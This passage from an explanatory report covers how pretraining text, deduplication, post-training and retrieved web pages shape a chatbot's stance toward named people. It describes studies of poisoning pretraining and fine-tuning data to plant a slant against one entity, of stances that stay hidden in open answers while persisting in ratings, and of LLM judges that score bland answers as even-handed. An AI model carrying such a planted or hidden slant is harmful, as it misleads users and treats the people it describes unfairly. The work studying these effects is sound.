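| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% |

About 87% of the answers about the figure used hedges such as "supposedly influential", which can sound careful while still being unfavourable.

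These ratings compare the figure with other topics, not each model's answers before and after training. Min and colleagues also audited the original models and found that Llama 3.1 already tended to portray the figure negatively, so its gap of 1.4 points may overstate the effect of the 100 pairs.

*VISTA* (2026) does report results from before and after training. It used small, one-sided datasets about particular entities, such as Boeing, to train three models that accept both images and text. On average, the share of negative answers about the target entity rose from 7% to 85% in one model, from 5% to 71% in another and from 6% to 56% in the third. Answers about other entities didn't shift. A small amount of text can therefore change a model's stance on one name without affecting the rest, so someone who checked the model's fairness by asking about other people would miss the change.

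In both experiments, the one-sided text was very concentrated and came last, after the models' main training. In the first experiment, it also had the same question-and-answer form as the test. These conditions would correspond to a small k in the shrinkage model. Fourteen articles scattered among trillions of words of pretraining text would probably have much less effect.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied pretraining itself. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text that included a fixed share of text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped company names, and measured how often the version favouring the chosen company got the higher probability. A model with no preference would score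 about 50%. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, a part of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests. These are the results for the smallest and largest models, averaged over three pairs of companies:

| Share of one-sided text | 65 million parameters, before tuning | After tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
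| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the larger model was much more sensitive to small amounts of one-sided text. One-sided text at 0.001% of the total raised its preference by 11 points, and a hundred times as much added only another 8. This levelling off roughly fits a shrinkage model, in which the first documents move the stance most once the language model has learned anything from them.

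Instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The remaining differences of two or three points in the largest model are too small to support firm conclusions with only 20 test items per company pair. The tuning included none of the one-sided text, so it seems to have weakened or hidden the preference without targeting it. But only one tuning recipe was tested, and developers can also change a model's stance in other ways during post-training.

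These doses are hard to translate into newspaper articles. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the smallest dose, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 400,000 words. The critic's fourteen articles, at 800 words each, come to 11,200 words. Even the smallest dose was therefore about 35 times the critic's entire output, in a model that saw far less other text than a commercial one does, which suggests the critic would have a weaker effect. But the web contains a great deal of other text about Boeing and Airbus and almost nothing else about the official, which suggests a stronger one. No experiment seems to have tested the critic's situation, with a handful of articles, a rare name and a large model.

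### Consistent and scattered accounts

The critic may also benefit from repeating one argument while the six other authors each write about something different. A consistent account might influence the model more than scattered ones, even if it made up a minority of the text.

Krestnikov (2026) studied a similar question in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using mathematics problems, which have undisputed answers. Krestnikov trained small models on text in which each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random, and in others they all followed the same false rule. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution the same method could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

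In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 59.0% when the errors were random. It got 48.8% when the errors followed a consistent false rule, or 49.3% after adjusting for the length of the solutions. The model modestly preferred the truth to scattered errors, but not to a consistent falsehood.

When both sides were consistent, the model favoured the more frequent one. If 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and if 80% did, it favoured the false one in 90%. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and again found no preference for the true version. The model did favour the correct solutions over one other kind of false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

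The test closest to the critic's situation gave each problem one correct solution and four random wrong ones. Frequency alone would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but it got 36%. With two wrong solutions, it got 45% rather than the expected 33%. So the consistent side got more probability than its frequency would predict, but still less than half.

A description can dominate what a chatbot writes about a person even when most of the training text describes that person in other ways. Suppose a critic writes 30% of the descriptions of an official and always uses the word "corrupt", while seven other people write 10% each and choose seven different words, such as "friendly" and "punctual". "Corrupt" is then the most likely single description, so a chatbot that always used its most likely word would call the official corrupt every time. If it picked words at random according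 to their probabilities, it would do so in 30% of its answers.

Krestnikov's experiment doesn't show that a false minority account would do as well as a true one, because the consistent solutions in the one-against-four test were also the correct ones. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to biography, because the rules of arithmetic determine the answer to the next problem, but nobody can calculate whether an official's next contract will be corrupt. Still, a critic's theme can make the critic's next article easier to predict, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts text.

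In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour truth because a true account is simpler to store than a collection of errors. He withdrew that argument after further tests failed to support it, and now writes that training offers "no inherent 'truth compass'". Pretraining can't be relied on to filter out the critic's accusation if it is false but consistent, and being true may not give it much of an advantage.

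Models seem to respond to signs of a source's reliability. Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on two conflicting biographies, in different styles, of each of 1,000 invented people, then checked which version's facts the model gave a higher probability. It favoured newspaper style over social media style for 60.7% of the test statements, newspaper style over novel style for 63.9%, and correct spelling over bad spelling for 59.5%. In another family of models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. A critic at a local newspaper might therefore have somewhat more influence on a model than a supporter who posts on Facebook, even if they wrote equal amounts.

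Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour styles that usually agree with the rest of the training text. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers. When one group of newspapers agreed with most of the other text about some people, the model also favoured that group's claims about different people. The researchers could also reverse the model's preference for the style of newspapers over that of novels by making the novels agree with the majority. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition can also override such preferences in documents that a model retrieves.

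Judging a source by its record on other subjects is sensible when there is no other evidence. If the critic reports accurately on the school budget and the bus timetable, readers have some reason to trust the articles about the official. But the critic could be accurate on those subjects and still have a grudge against the official. Li and colleagues tested only facts, such as birthplaces and employers, so the effect on tone is uncertain.

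When accounts conflict, a model may keep both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half the people had a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as which university they attended. The researchers compared these models with others trained without the contradictions. Both kinds of model grew steadily more confident of an answer through most of their layers. In the last few layers, the models trained on contradictory biographies became uncertain again as the competing answer gained probability.

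If tone works in the same way, a model with a stance of −0.30 might describe the person scathingly in some answers and pleasantly in others, rather than being mildly critical in every answer.

How often a name appears can also matter, regardless of tone. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes small models trained to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. The models went through a phase of relying on how often each name appeared, and those given little training on the task never learned to answer correctly. The same phases appeared in a much larger open model, OLMo 2 32B. If this shortcut extends to people, a model might rate the official as more important than a colleague because the critic has mentioned the official so often.

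### Copies that survive cleaning

Developers try to limit repetition by removing duplicates from the training text. For the open model *K2-V2* (2025), developers removed about 17% of documents as exact duplicates, then grouped near-duplicates and kept one from each group. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier research in which removing exact repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. The same research found exact duplication rates of 18.6% in a dataset of news articles and 6.7% in a general web dataset.

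*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively cleaned datasets contain near-duplicates and pages that repeat the same content in other words. CulturaX had been deduplicated, yet Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents in it that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

Slightly altered copies of a text can reinforce one another almost as much as exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, added short passages to a model's training text, then measured how well they could tell these passages from ones the model had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for one copy and 0.90 for ten exact copies. It was still 0.87 when each of the ten copies had four of its roughly one hundred tokens changed, and 0.68 when about a third were changed. So if newspapers shorten an agency story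 or rewrite its first paragraph, a model may still learn it better than a story that appeared once.

The arrest story in forty newspapers (tone −0.6) and the one later report that prosecutors dropped the charge (+0.2) show how much this could matter. With the same illustrative prior and k, the stance depends on how many copies survive:

| Copies of the arrest story left | Calculation | Stance |
|---|---|---|
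| 40 | (1 − 24 + 0.2) / 51 | −0.45 |
| 10 | (1 − 6 + 0.2) / 21 | −0.23 |
| 1 | (1 − 0.6 + 0.2) / 12 | +0.05 |

Removing every copy but one would help this suspect a great deal, but not the official whose critic wrote fourteen separate articles.

A critic's words also spread through quotation. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists quoted text among the material that often repeats across documents, and notes that most developers remove duplicates at the level of whole documents. Some also look for repeated passages, but a short insult could be shorter than the minimum length they check for. If five reporters write different articles that all quote the critic calling the official "a disgrace to this town", all five quotations may remain in the training text.

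Removing duplicates could also do harm when a newspaper corrects a story. Suppose it adds a sentence to an old arrest report saying that prosecutors dropped the charge. The two versions are nearly identical, so a developer's program might keep only one. If it keeps the older version, the model won't learn from the report that prosecutors dropped the charge.

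## How post-training and developers change the stance

A pretrained model that has picked up the critic's view of an official may respond to a user's question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, but the people who write the example answers and rate its responses have almost certainly never heard of the official.

Post-training probably adds no information about a person with little source coverage. But it can change how the model writes about everybody, including how readily it uses words like "corrupt" and how often it adds "critics say". Developers can make further changes with a system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) or with filters that block some answers.

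### Four possible effects

In the earlier illustration, pretraining left a model with a stance of −0.30 toward the official with 20 documents. Post-training could leave that stance alone, mute it, replace it with a manner the developer prefers, or hide it in open answers while it persists in ratings. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Effect of post-training | What the chatbot might write | Tone of the description | Stance in the model's ratings |
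|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the stance alone | "steered contracts to a cousin" | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Mutes it | "faced questions about contracts" | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Replaces it | "a dedicated public servant" | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Hides it | "has served on the council since 2015" | 0 | −0.30 |

A hidden stance may do more harm than an open one, because readers have no reason to look for it. A landlord might read the bland description in the last row, then ask the same chatbot to give each of five applicants a score out of ten, and get a low score for the official.

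None of the four descriptions is always the fairest. If the official did steer contracts to a cousin, a balanced account would mention it prominently, so the descriptions in the last three rows are slanted in the official's favour. If the critic made the story up, the muted version still repeats the false claim in milder terms.

The clearest measurement of muting involves companies. When Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another during pretraining, instruction tuning removed most of it in their largest model. No one seems to have run the same test with a named person. A prompt can also mute a slant without retraining. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

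### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

The best evidence of how developers affect a model's view of named people comes from finished chatbots. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. They took the names from Pantheon, a Wikipedia-based database of well-known people, and kept only those with a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations. They questioned each model in each of those languages it supported, for a total of 77 combinations of model and language.

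The scoring had two steps. The model first received a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with no hint that anyone would analyse the reply. Then, in a new conversation, the same model read the description, which was attributed only to "someone", and rated what the writer probably thought of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. In an example from the 2024 preprint by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, Claude described Snowden's leak of classified information and the debate it started, then rated the description as neutral. The researchers converted these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1.

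GPT-4 also used each person's English Wikipedia summary to assign them tags from a list of 61, such as support for the European Union or involvement in corruption. Buyl and colleagues then compared the relative differences in average scores for each tag, because some models and languages produced higher ratings for almost everyone. Ratings in Arabic and Chinese were the most positive on average, and those in Russian were the least positive.

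In English, French and Spanish, models gave relatively high scores to people associated with human rights, equality and environmental protection. In Chinese, they gave relatively high scores to people with pro-China positions and very low scores to China's critics. This fits the language differences that Waight and colleagues found.

The contrast was sharper when the researchers compared models by both language and origin. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

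Comparing models from the same country in the same language shows more about how developers differ. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with economic strategy and central planning.

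Among the other American models, those from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, which makes it harder to conclude that each model has its company's politics. The method may explain part of this pattern. Buyl and colleagues compared each developer's models with the other American ones, so an outlier such as Gemini could make the rest look more alike than they are.

Some differences concerned conduct as well as ideology. Models from Arabic-speaking countries gave relatively high scores to people with the corruption tag, and Russian models gave them relatively low ones. It's hard to see how both could be balanced accounts of the same people. But the study can't show which is more balanced, because Buyl and colleagues chose not to define a neutral position and the tags depend on English Wikipedia.

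Study co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan (2026), in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation". The researchers questioned the models in November and December 2024, so the models are now two years old.

The study measures finished products, so it can't separate post-training from the choice of pretraining text, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check every description against Wikipedia, and discarded the 14% that were refusals or did not match. YandexGPT replied to a question about Hunter Biden by suggesting a web search, and a content filter blocked Gemini's answer about Jeffrey Epstein. A developer who blocks answers about controversial people can therefore change what users read without changing the scores.

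The study also excluded most of the least-known people. If fewer than half of the models gave a usable answer about someone in a given language, the researchers removed that person's results in that language because the person might be too obscure. This was sensible for comparing ideologies, but it makes the study a poor guide to how developers' choices affect a model's view of someone like a town councillor.

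### The same sentence about different people

In Buyl and colleagues' second step, the model could see whom the description was about, so its rating might reflect its view of the person more than the wording of the text. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) tested this directly in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*.

The researchers took 450 sentences from European political news, equally divided among positive, neutral and negative, and chose only sentences in which one politician's name could replace another's. A typical sentence might credit someone with helping to solve a conflict. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians in turn and asked seven chat models to label the sentiment toward the person. Doing this in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese produced nearly 25 million labels.

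A model that judged only the sentences would give every name the same average, close to zero. The actual averages, on a scale from −1 to +1, included these:

| Name in the sentences | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime | +0.14 |
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.12 |
| Highest-scoring invented name | +0.04 |
| Lowest-scoring invented name | −0.06 |
| Donald Trump | −0.23 |
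| Marine Le Pen | −0.28 |
| Joseph Stalin | −0.34 |
| Adolf Hitler | −0.81 |

We would expect a score of −0.23 if a model labelled about 23 in every 100 sentences one step too low, for example by calling a neutral sentence negative. Most politicians' names had a weaker effect than those in the table, which come from the two extremes.

Models labelled sentences more positively when they named left-wing, centre-left or centrist politicians, and more negatively when they named right-wing or far-right ones. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages, and stronger in the larger versions of Llama and Qwen than in the smaller ones.

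This design partly avoids the problem that some criticism is deserved. A sentence that credits Stalin with solving a conflict is positive regardless of what else he did, so a model that labels it negative is wrong, even if its negative view of him is entirely fair. The test can show that this view affects a task where it is irrelevant, but not whether the view is fair.

Elbouanani and colleagues also replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country, and most of the difference between political groups disappeared. Small effects remained. Women's names scored +0.03 on average and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names scored lower. So if a councillor's name isn't in a model's training data, it should barely affect how the model interprets a sentence about them. A name that appears there in fourteen hostile articles might have more effect,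 but the researchers didn't test this because they chose politicians who are often in the news.

Replacing a person's name with an invented one could also help anyone who uses an LLM judge to score articles about that person. In most of the tests, invented names made the labels more consistent and slightly more accurate.

### Forced choices between leaders

A model's choices can reveal a stance that its polite descriptions leave out. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on pairs of statements that differed only in the name of a leader or party. The models had to pick the more logically plausible statement. The researchers varied the order of the names and repeated each question three times.

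Statements that models linked to Biden, Obama or Kennedy were positive 93.0% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Trump, Nixon and Bush. In the results for India, models linked Narendra Modi to positive and negative statements about equally often, while Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an earlier prime minister from the same party, got mostly positive ones.

These percentages may overstate the strength of the stance, because a model that finds one statement only slightly more plausible than the other can still choose it every time. Some of the choices may also be fair. Nixon resigned over Watergate, so a model that links him rather than Kennedy to an abuse of power isn't necessarily slanted. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding such problems, though the basic pattern they found agrees with the sentence-labelling results.

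Both studies are good evidence that stances toward famous people persist in ratings and choices after post-training. They don't establish that post-training hides those stances in open-ended answers, because neither study asked the same models to describe the same politicians freely. If it does, a person with little coverage could be worse off than a president, because thousands of people look for bias in what chatbots write about presidents, but probably nobody would check how a chatbot ranks a local official.

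### Which stage a model's positions resemble

Researchers can follow a stance from one training stage to the next only if the developer publishes both the data and the intermediate versions of the model. OLMo 3 is one of the few models that allow this. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* uses eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, to compare each OLMo 3 dataset with the version of the model trained on it.

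| Training stage | Correlation between data and model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 0.92 | 1.77 |
| Later pretraining on more carefully filtered text | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Post-training on example conversations | 0.96 | 6.28 |
| Post-training on preferred answers | 0.93 | 4.46 |

The pretrained model already leaned the same way as the finished chatbot on these issues. Later stages changed how strongly and consistently it expressed its positions. About 2.5% of the post-training documents were political, compared with 5.4% in pretraining, but the political text in post-training was more one-sided.

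The slightly higher correlation for the example conversations doesn't mean that they had the most influence. With only eight issues, the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.62 to 0.99 for main pretraining and 0.80 to 0.99 for the example conversations). The datasets also lean the same way on every issue, so a model that learned all its positions in pretraining would still match the post-training data quite well.

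For policy issues, then, post-training seems mostly to have left the stance unchanged. Post-training data include plenty of text about taxes and immigration that can reinforce what the model learned earlier, but probably none about a person with little coverage, such as the official. Nothing in the data would specifically strengthen or contradict the critic's view, so only the general habits would apply.

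### What developers promise and test

Some developers openly try to shape those habits. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the principle that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that fit a set of chosen traits. One trait, quoted in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic is trying to replace whatever political manner Claude picked up from its training text.

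Anthropic tests the result with pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens healthcare. A fair model should argue both sides equally thoroughly. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test also measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer.

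In Anthropic's November 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced the first two. The results deserve some caution because Anthropic was testing its own model against competitors, but it published its method and acknowledged that researchers have no agreed definition of political bias.

The choice of judge also mattered. Claude graded the answers, and Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. An LLM judge can thus rate a bland answer as fair, and a test that relied on such a judge would give a model higher scores for muting or hiding its stance.

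These tests respond to a political dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". The companies' focus on left and right makes sense, but a person with one hostile biographer has a different problem, and the two may even belong to the same party.

Neither company's test seems designed to cover such people. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* bases its prompts on common tasks and political topics, not on a sample of individuals. OpenAI left web search out of its test, although search may supply most of a chatbot's information about a local official.

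Paired prompts about Councillor Hale, the invented councillor from the pretraining example, could also miss a difference in how specific the essays are. A model could write an essay praising Hale and an equally long and fluent one attacking the councillor, but the attack might contain fourteen articles' worth of detail about contracts while the praise would fit any councillor. A judge might well call the pair even-handed, but most readers would find the attack more convincing.

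A model's default stance may not hold in ordinary use either. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, found that models shifted their answers toward the politics a user declared. If models also do this when describing individuals, a user who mentions disliking Hale may get a harsher description than the developer's tests suggest.

### When models disagree about one person

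If two models learned from the same text and still disagree about a person, the sources can't be the whole explanation. Gemini and Grok may be such a case. Both are American models, they answered in the same language, and the people they described are so famous that any large sample of the web should contain similar material about them. The developers' choices therefore probably caused at least some of the disagreement. But neither company publishes its full training data, so the text may still have differed.

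The argument is much weaker for a person few sources cover, since the critic's blog may be in only one of the two datasets. The models could then disagree completely about Hale even if their developers post-trained them the same way.

Agreement between models is ambiguous too. Kumar and colleagues conclude from the similar results across developers that the problem is systemic. Shared training text would explain the similarity, but so would similar post-training or real differences in how the leaders behaved.

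Disagreement between two models also doesn't rule out the critic's influence. Suppose two models learned from identical text and, as in the earlier illustration, both would have a stance of +0.14 toward the official without the critic's articles but have −0.30 with them. The first model's developer leaves stances unchanged. The second model's developer halves every stance and then adds 0.20, because it wants its chatbot to be kind about people.

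| | Without the critic | With the critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | +0.14 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| Second model | +0.27 | +0.05 | −0.22 |

The two models' stances toward the official now differ by 0.35, and the second model sounds mildly positive, but the critic lowered both stances. Post-training halved the pass-through in the second model, and the added positivity hid the remaining effect. If the critic's accusations are false, the second model still treats the official unfairly compared with everyone else.

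Researchers could separate the two causes by questioning an open model such as OLMo 3 about the same person before and after post-training. Both versions would share the same pretraining text, so any change in stance would have to come from post-training.

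## How searched web pages shape the answer about a person

A chatbot with web search can find the critic's articles about Councillor Hale even if its model learned nothing about Hale in training. The answer then depends on which pages the search returns, how many of them the model reads and how readily it accepts their claims.

### From a question to five pages

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether Hale is trustworthy. Hale has the same coverage as the official in the earlier example, with 14 documents by the critic (tone −0.8) and six by other authors (tone +0.2).

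The chatbot first turns the question into search queries. A query such as "Councillor Hale controversy" matches the critic's articles better than it matches a report on a charity run. If the first results mention contracts, the next query might be "Hale council contracts", and only the critic has written about those contracts.

The search engine then ranks the pages. The critic's articles probably have Hale's name in the headline and in most paragraphs, while the charity report may mention Hale once, so the articles are likely to rank higher even for a neutral query. Ranking also works less well for obscure names. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), search programs that match text by meaning work well mainly for common names that appeared in their training data, and they do much worse than plain keyword search on simple questions about particular people and things. A search for Hale could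 miss a relevant page or return pages about a different Hale.

A search engine can rank only the pages it has collected. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of pages from editorially independent public media in English web crawls fell several-fold after mid-2024, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed much less. The paper attributes this to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. Those crawls mainly supply training data, but blocking can affect search too. If Hale's local newspaper blocks search engines and the critic's blog doesn't, the newspaper's reporting won't reach the chatbot.

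Finally, the system chooses a few pages for the model to read. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, used a test system that gives the model the five highest-ranked documents. If a system like this picked five of Hale's 20 documents at random, the critic would have written at least three of them 87% of the time and all five 13% of the time. If the ranking favoured the critic, the most likely result would be that the critic wrote all five.

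If 2,000 documents cover someone and the critic still wrote 14 of them, a random choice of five would include at least one of the critic's articles only about 3% of the time. A query about the contracts could still return the critic's articles, but other reporters have probably covered the same accusation, so the search could return their accounts instead. If only five pages about a person exist, the model may read all of them, so their ranking hardly matters.

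Search can also help someone like Hale. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without search, on little-known facts that sources disagree about. Even the best model recalled both accounts only 52.4% of the time. A model may have learned nothing from a single article reporting that an investigation cleared Hale, but a search can still find that article.

The model then turns the five pages into a paragraph and can easily leave out the critic's name. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites earlier research in which models rarely gave a separate answer for each source when sources disagreed. The landlord might read that "critics have questioned Hale's handling of contracts", though there is only one critic. And if one of the five pages is an AI-written encyclopedia article based on the blog, the critic is in effect the source of that page too.

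### Measuring how far a page moves an answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores for the effect of a text on a model's answer. The persuasion score compares the probability of each possible answer with and without the text:

persuasion = Σ P(answer | text, question) × ln [P(answer | text, question) / P(answer | question)],

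where the sum runs over all possible answers. A score of 0 means that the text changed nothing. The susceptibility score belongs to a question about a particular person or thing, and is the average persuasion score over many texts, weighted by how likely each text is:

susceptibility = Σ P(text) × persuasion(text).

Suppose a model without search gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each when asked whether Hale is honest. After it reads one of the critic's articles, "no" rises to 90%. The persuasion score is

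0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

An admirer's article that raised "yes" to 90% would also score 0.37. If these were the only two texts and equally likely, Hale's susceptibility for this question would be 0.37, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69. For a famous politician, a hostile article might raise "no" only from 50% to 60%, which gives a persuasion score of about 0.02. That shift is a quarter as large as the shift for Hale, but the score is about 18 times smaller, so these scores are a poor substitute for pass-through.

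Du and colleagues tested 122 types of question, such as what a country's official language is, each with 50 real people, places or things and 50 invented ones. In one model, Pythia 6.9B, answers about the real names were significantly less susceptible to a supplied text than answers about the invented ones for 73 of the 122 types (60%) when the question was open and 61 (50%) when it was yes-or-no. Susceptibility tended to be lower when a name and its correct answer appeared close together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Adding a word like "definitely" made a text more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones.

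This supports the idea that a page has more influence when a model knows little about the subject, though the difference wasn't significant for many types of question. Pythia is also a small, old model with no training as an assistant, and the researchers looked only at the first word or word fragment of each answer.

The persuasion score has another drawback for studying slant: it gives the critic and the admirer the same 0.37. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* with a targeted score, which measures how much closer a text brings the model's answers to a chosen target. On a rating scale from 0 to 9, a text that moves a model's rating from 3 to 7 scores (6 − 2) / 9 ≈ 0.44 if the target is 9, and −0.44 if the target is 0. They also found that contradictory information influenced a model more at the start or end of a long text than in the middle.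 A search engine's first result may therefore influence the answer more than its third, if the system presents the pages in order of rank.

### Tests on newer models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one version, the model read a confident false sentence before each question, such as a claim that the wrong person had directed a film. In a second version, the model answered first and then read the false sentence, with a note that a new source disagreed. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, for subjects with few and many Wikipedia page views.

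| Model | False sentence first, obscure subjects | False sentence first, famous subjects | Model answered first, obscure subjects | Model answered first, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

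A chatbot with search usually reads the pages before it answers, as in the first two columns, where fame did almost nothing to prevent false answers except with Llama. The models may have agreed with the false sentence so consistently because nothing in the prompt invited them to question it, so they may not be as ready to believe any web page. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude adopted the false answer only 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%, though DeepSeek still did so 70.8% of the time.

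Familiarity mattered much more when the instructions let the model weigh both sources. For *FutureBench* (2026), Lai and Huang used another model to write short news-style passages that gave a false answer to a question about a real event. They warned the tested models that the passage might be wrong and told them to give the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of events that happened before its training data ended and 92.0% of events that happened after. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%.

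A question about Hale is like one about a recent event, because the model has little or nothing to compare the page with. Relying on the page is often sensible then. When the passage about a recent event was true, GPT-5.1 answered correctly 86.9% of the time. A model that discounted every page about an unknown official would disregard a well-documented account of corruption as well as a smear.

Telling a model to check a passage can make it more likely to repeat the passage's errors. One of Lai and Huang's prompts asked the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy and then answer from it. With this prompt, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers about older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, apparently because the prompt also gave the passage priority over what the model knew. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge restored nearly all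 the correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost. Such a warning is of little use when the model knows nothing else about the subject. On a set of recent events, the same prompt reduced o4-mini's adoption of false answers only from 82.3% to 75.2%.

These experiments tested facts, such as who directed a film, but whether someone is trustworthy is a judgement. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models persuaded one another more easily on subjective questions than on objective ones. The tests of facts may therefore understate how far a hostile page can move a model's opinion of Hale, although a debate between two models is quite different from a web search.

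### Prestigious sources and repeated ones

If the five pages disagree, the model's answer depends on how much weight it gives each of them. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on pairs of contradictory tables about an invented person, place or product. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

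A critic with a newspaper column would therefore probably have more influence than one who posts the same words on social media. The preference for government sources could help Hale, since the council's website might outweigh a critic with no official position. That advantage is fair if the critic is wrong, but not if the council is protecting one of its own members.

Repetition could reverse these preferences. When a government agency contradicted a social media user, the models tended to favour the agency. But when the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured the user, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The average shift was 34 points when the two identical tables came from different users, but only 6 points when a single table named both users as its sources. Repeating the text affected the models far more than naming a second person who agreed with it.

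Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues then retrained one small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. The retraining, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

The experiment used exact copies, but the critic's 14 articles about Hale make the same accusation in different words, so their effect could be weaker. The experiment's result would apply more directly to the arrest story in forty newspapers, if a search returned several copies of it and only one report that prosecutors had dropped the charge.

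### True pages and one-sided answers

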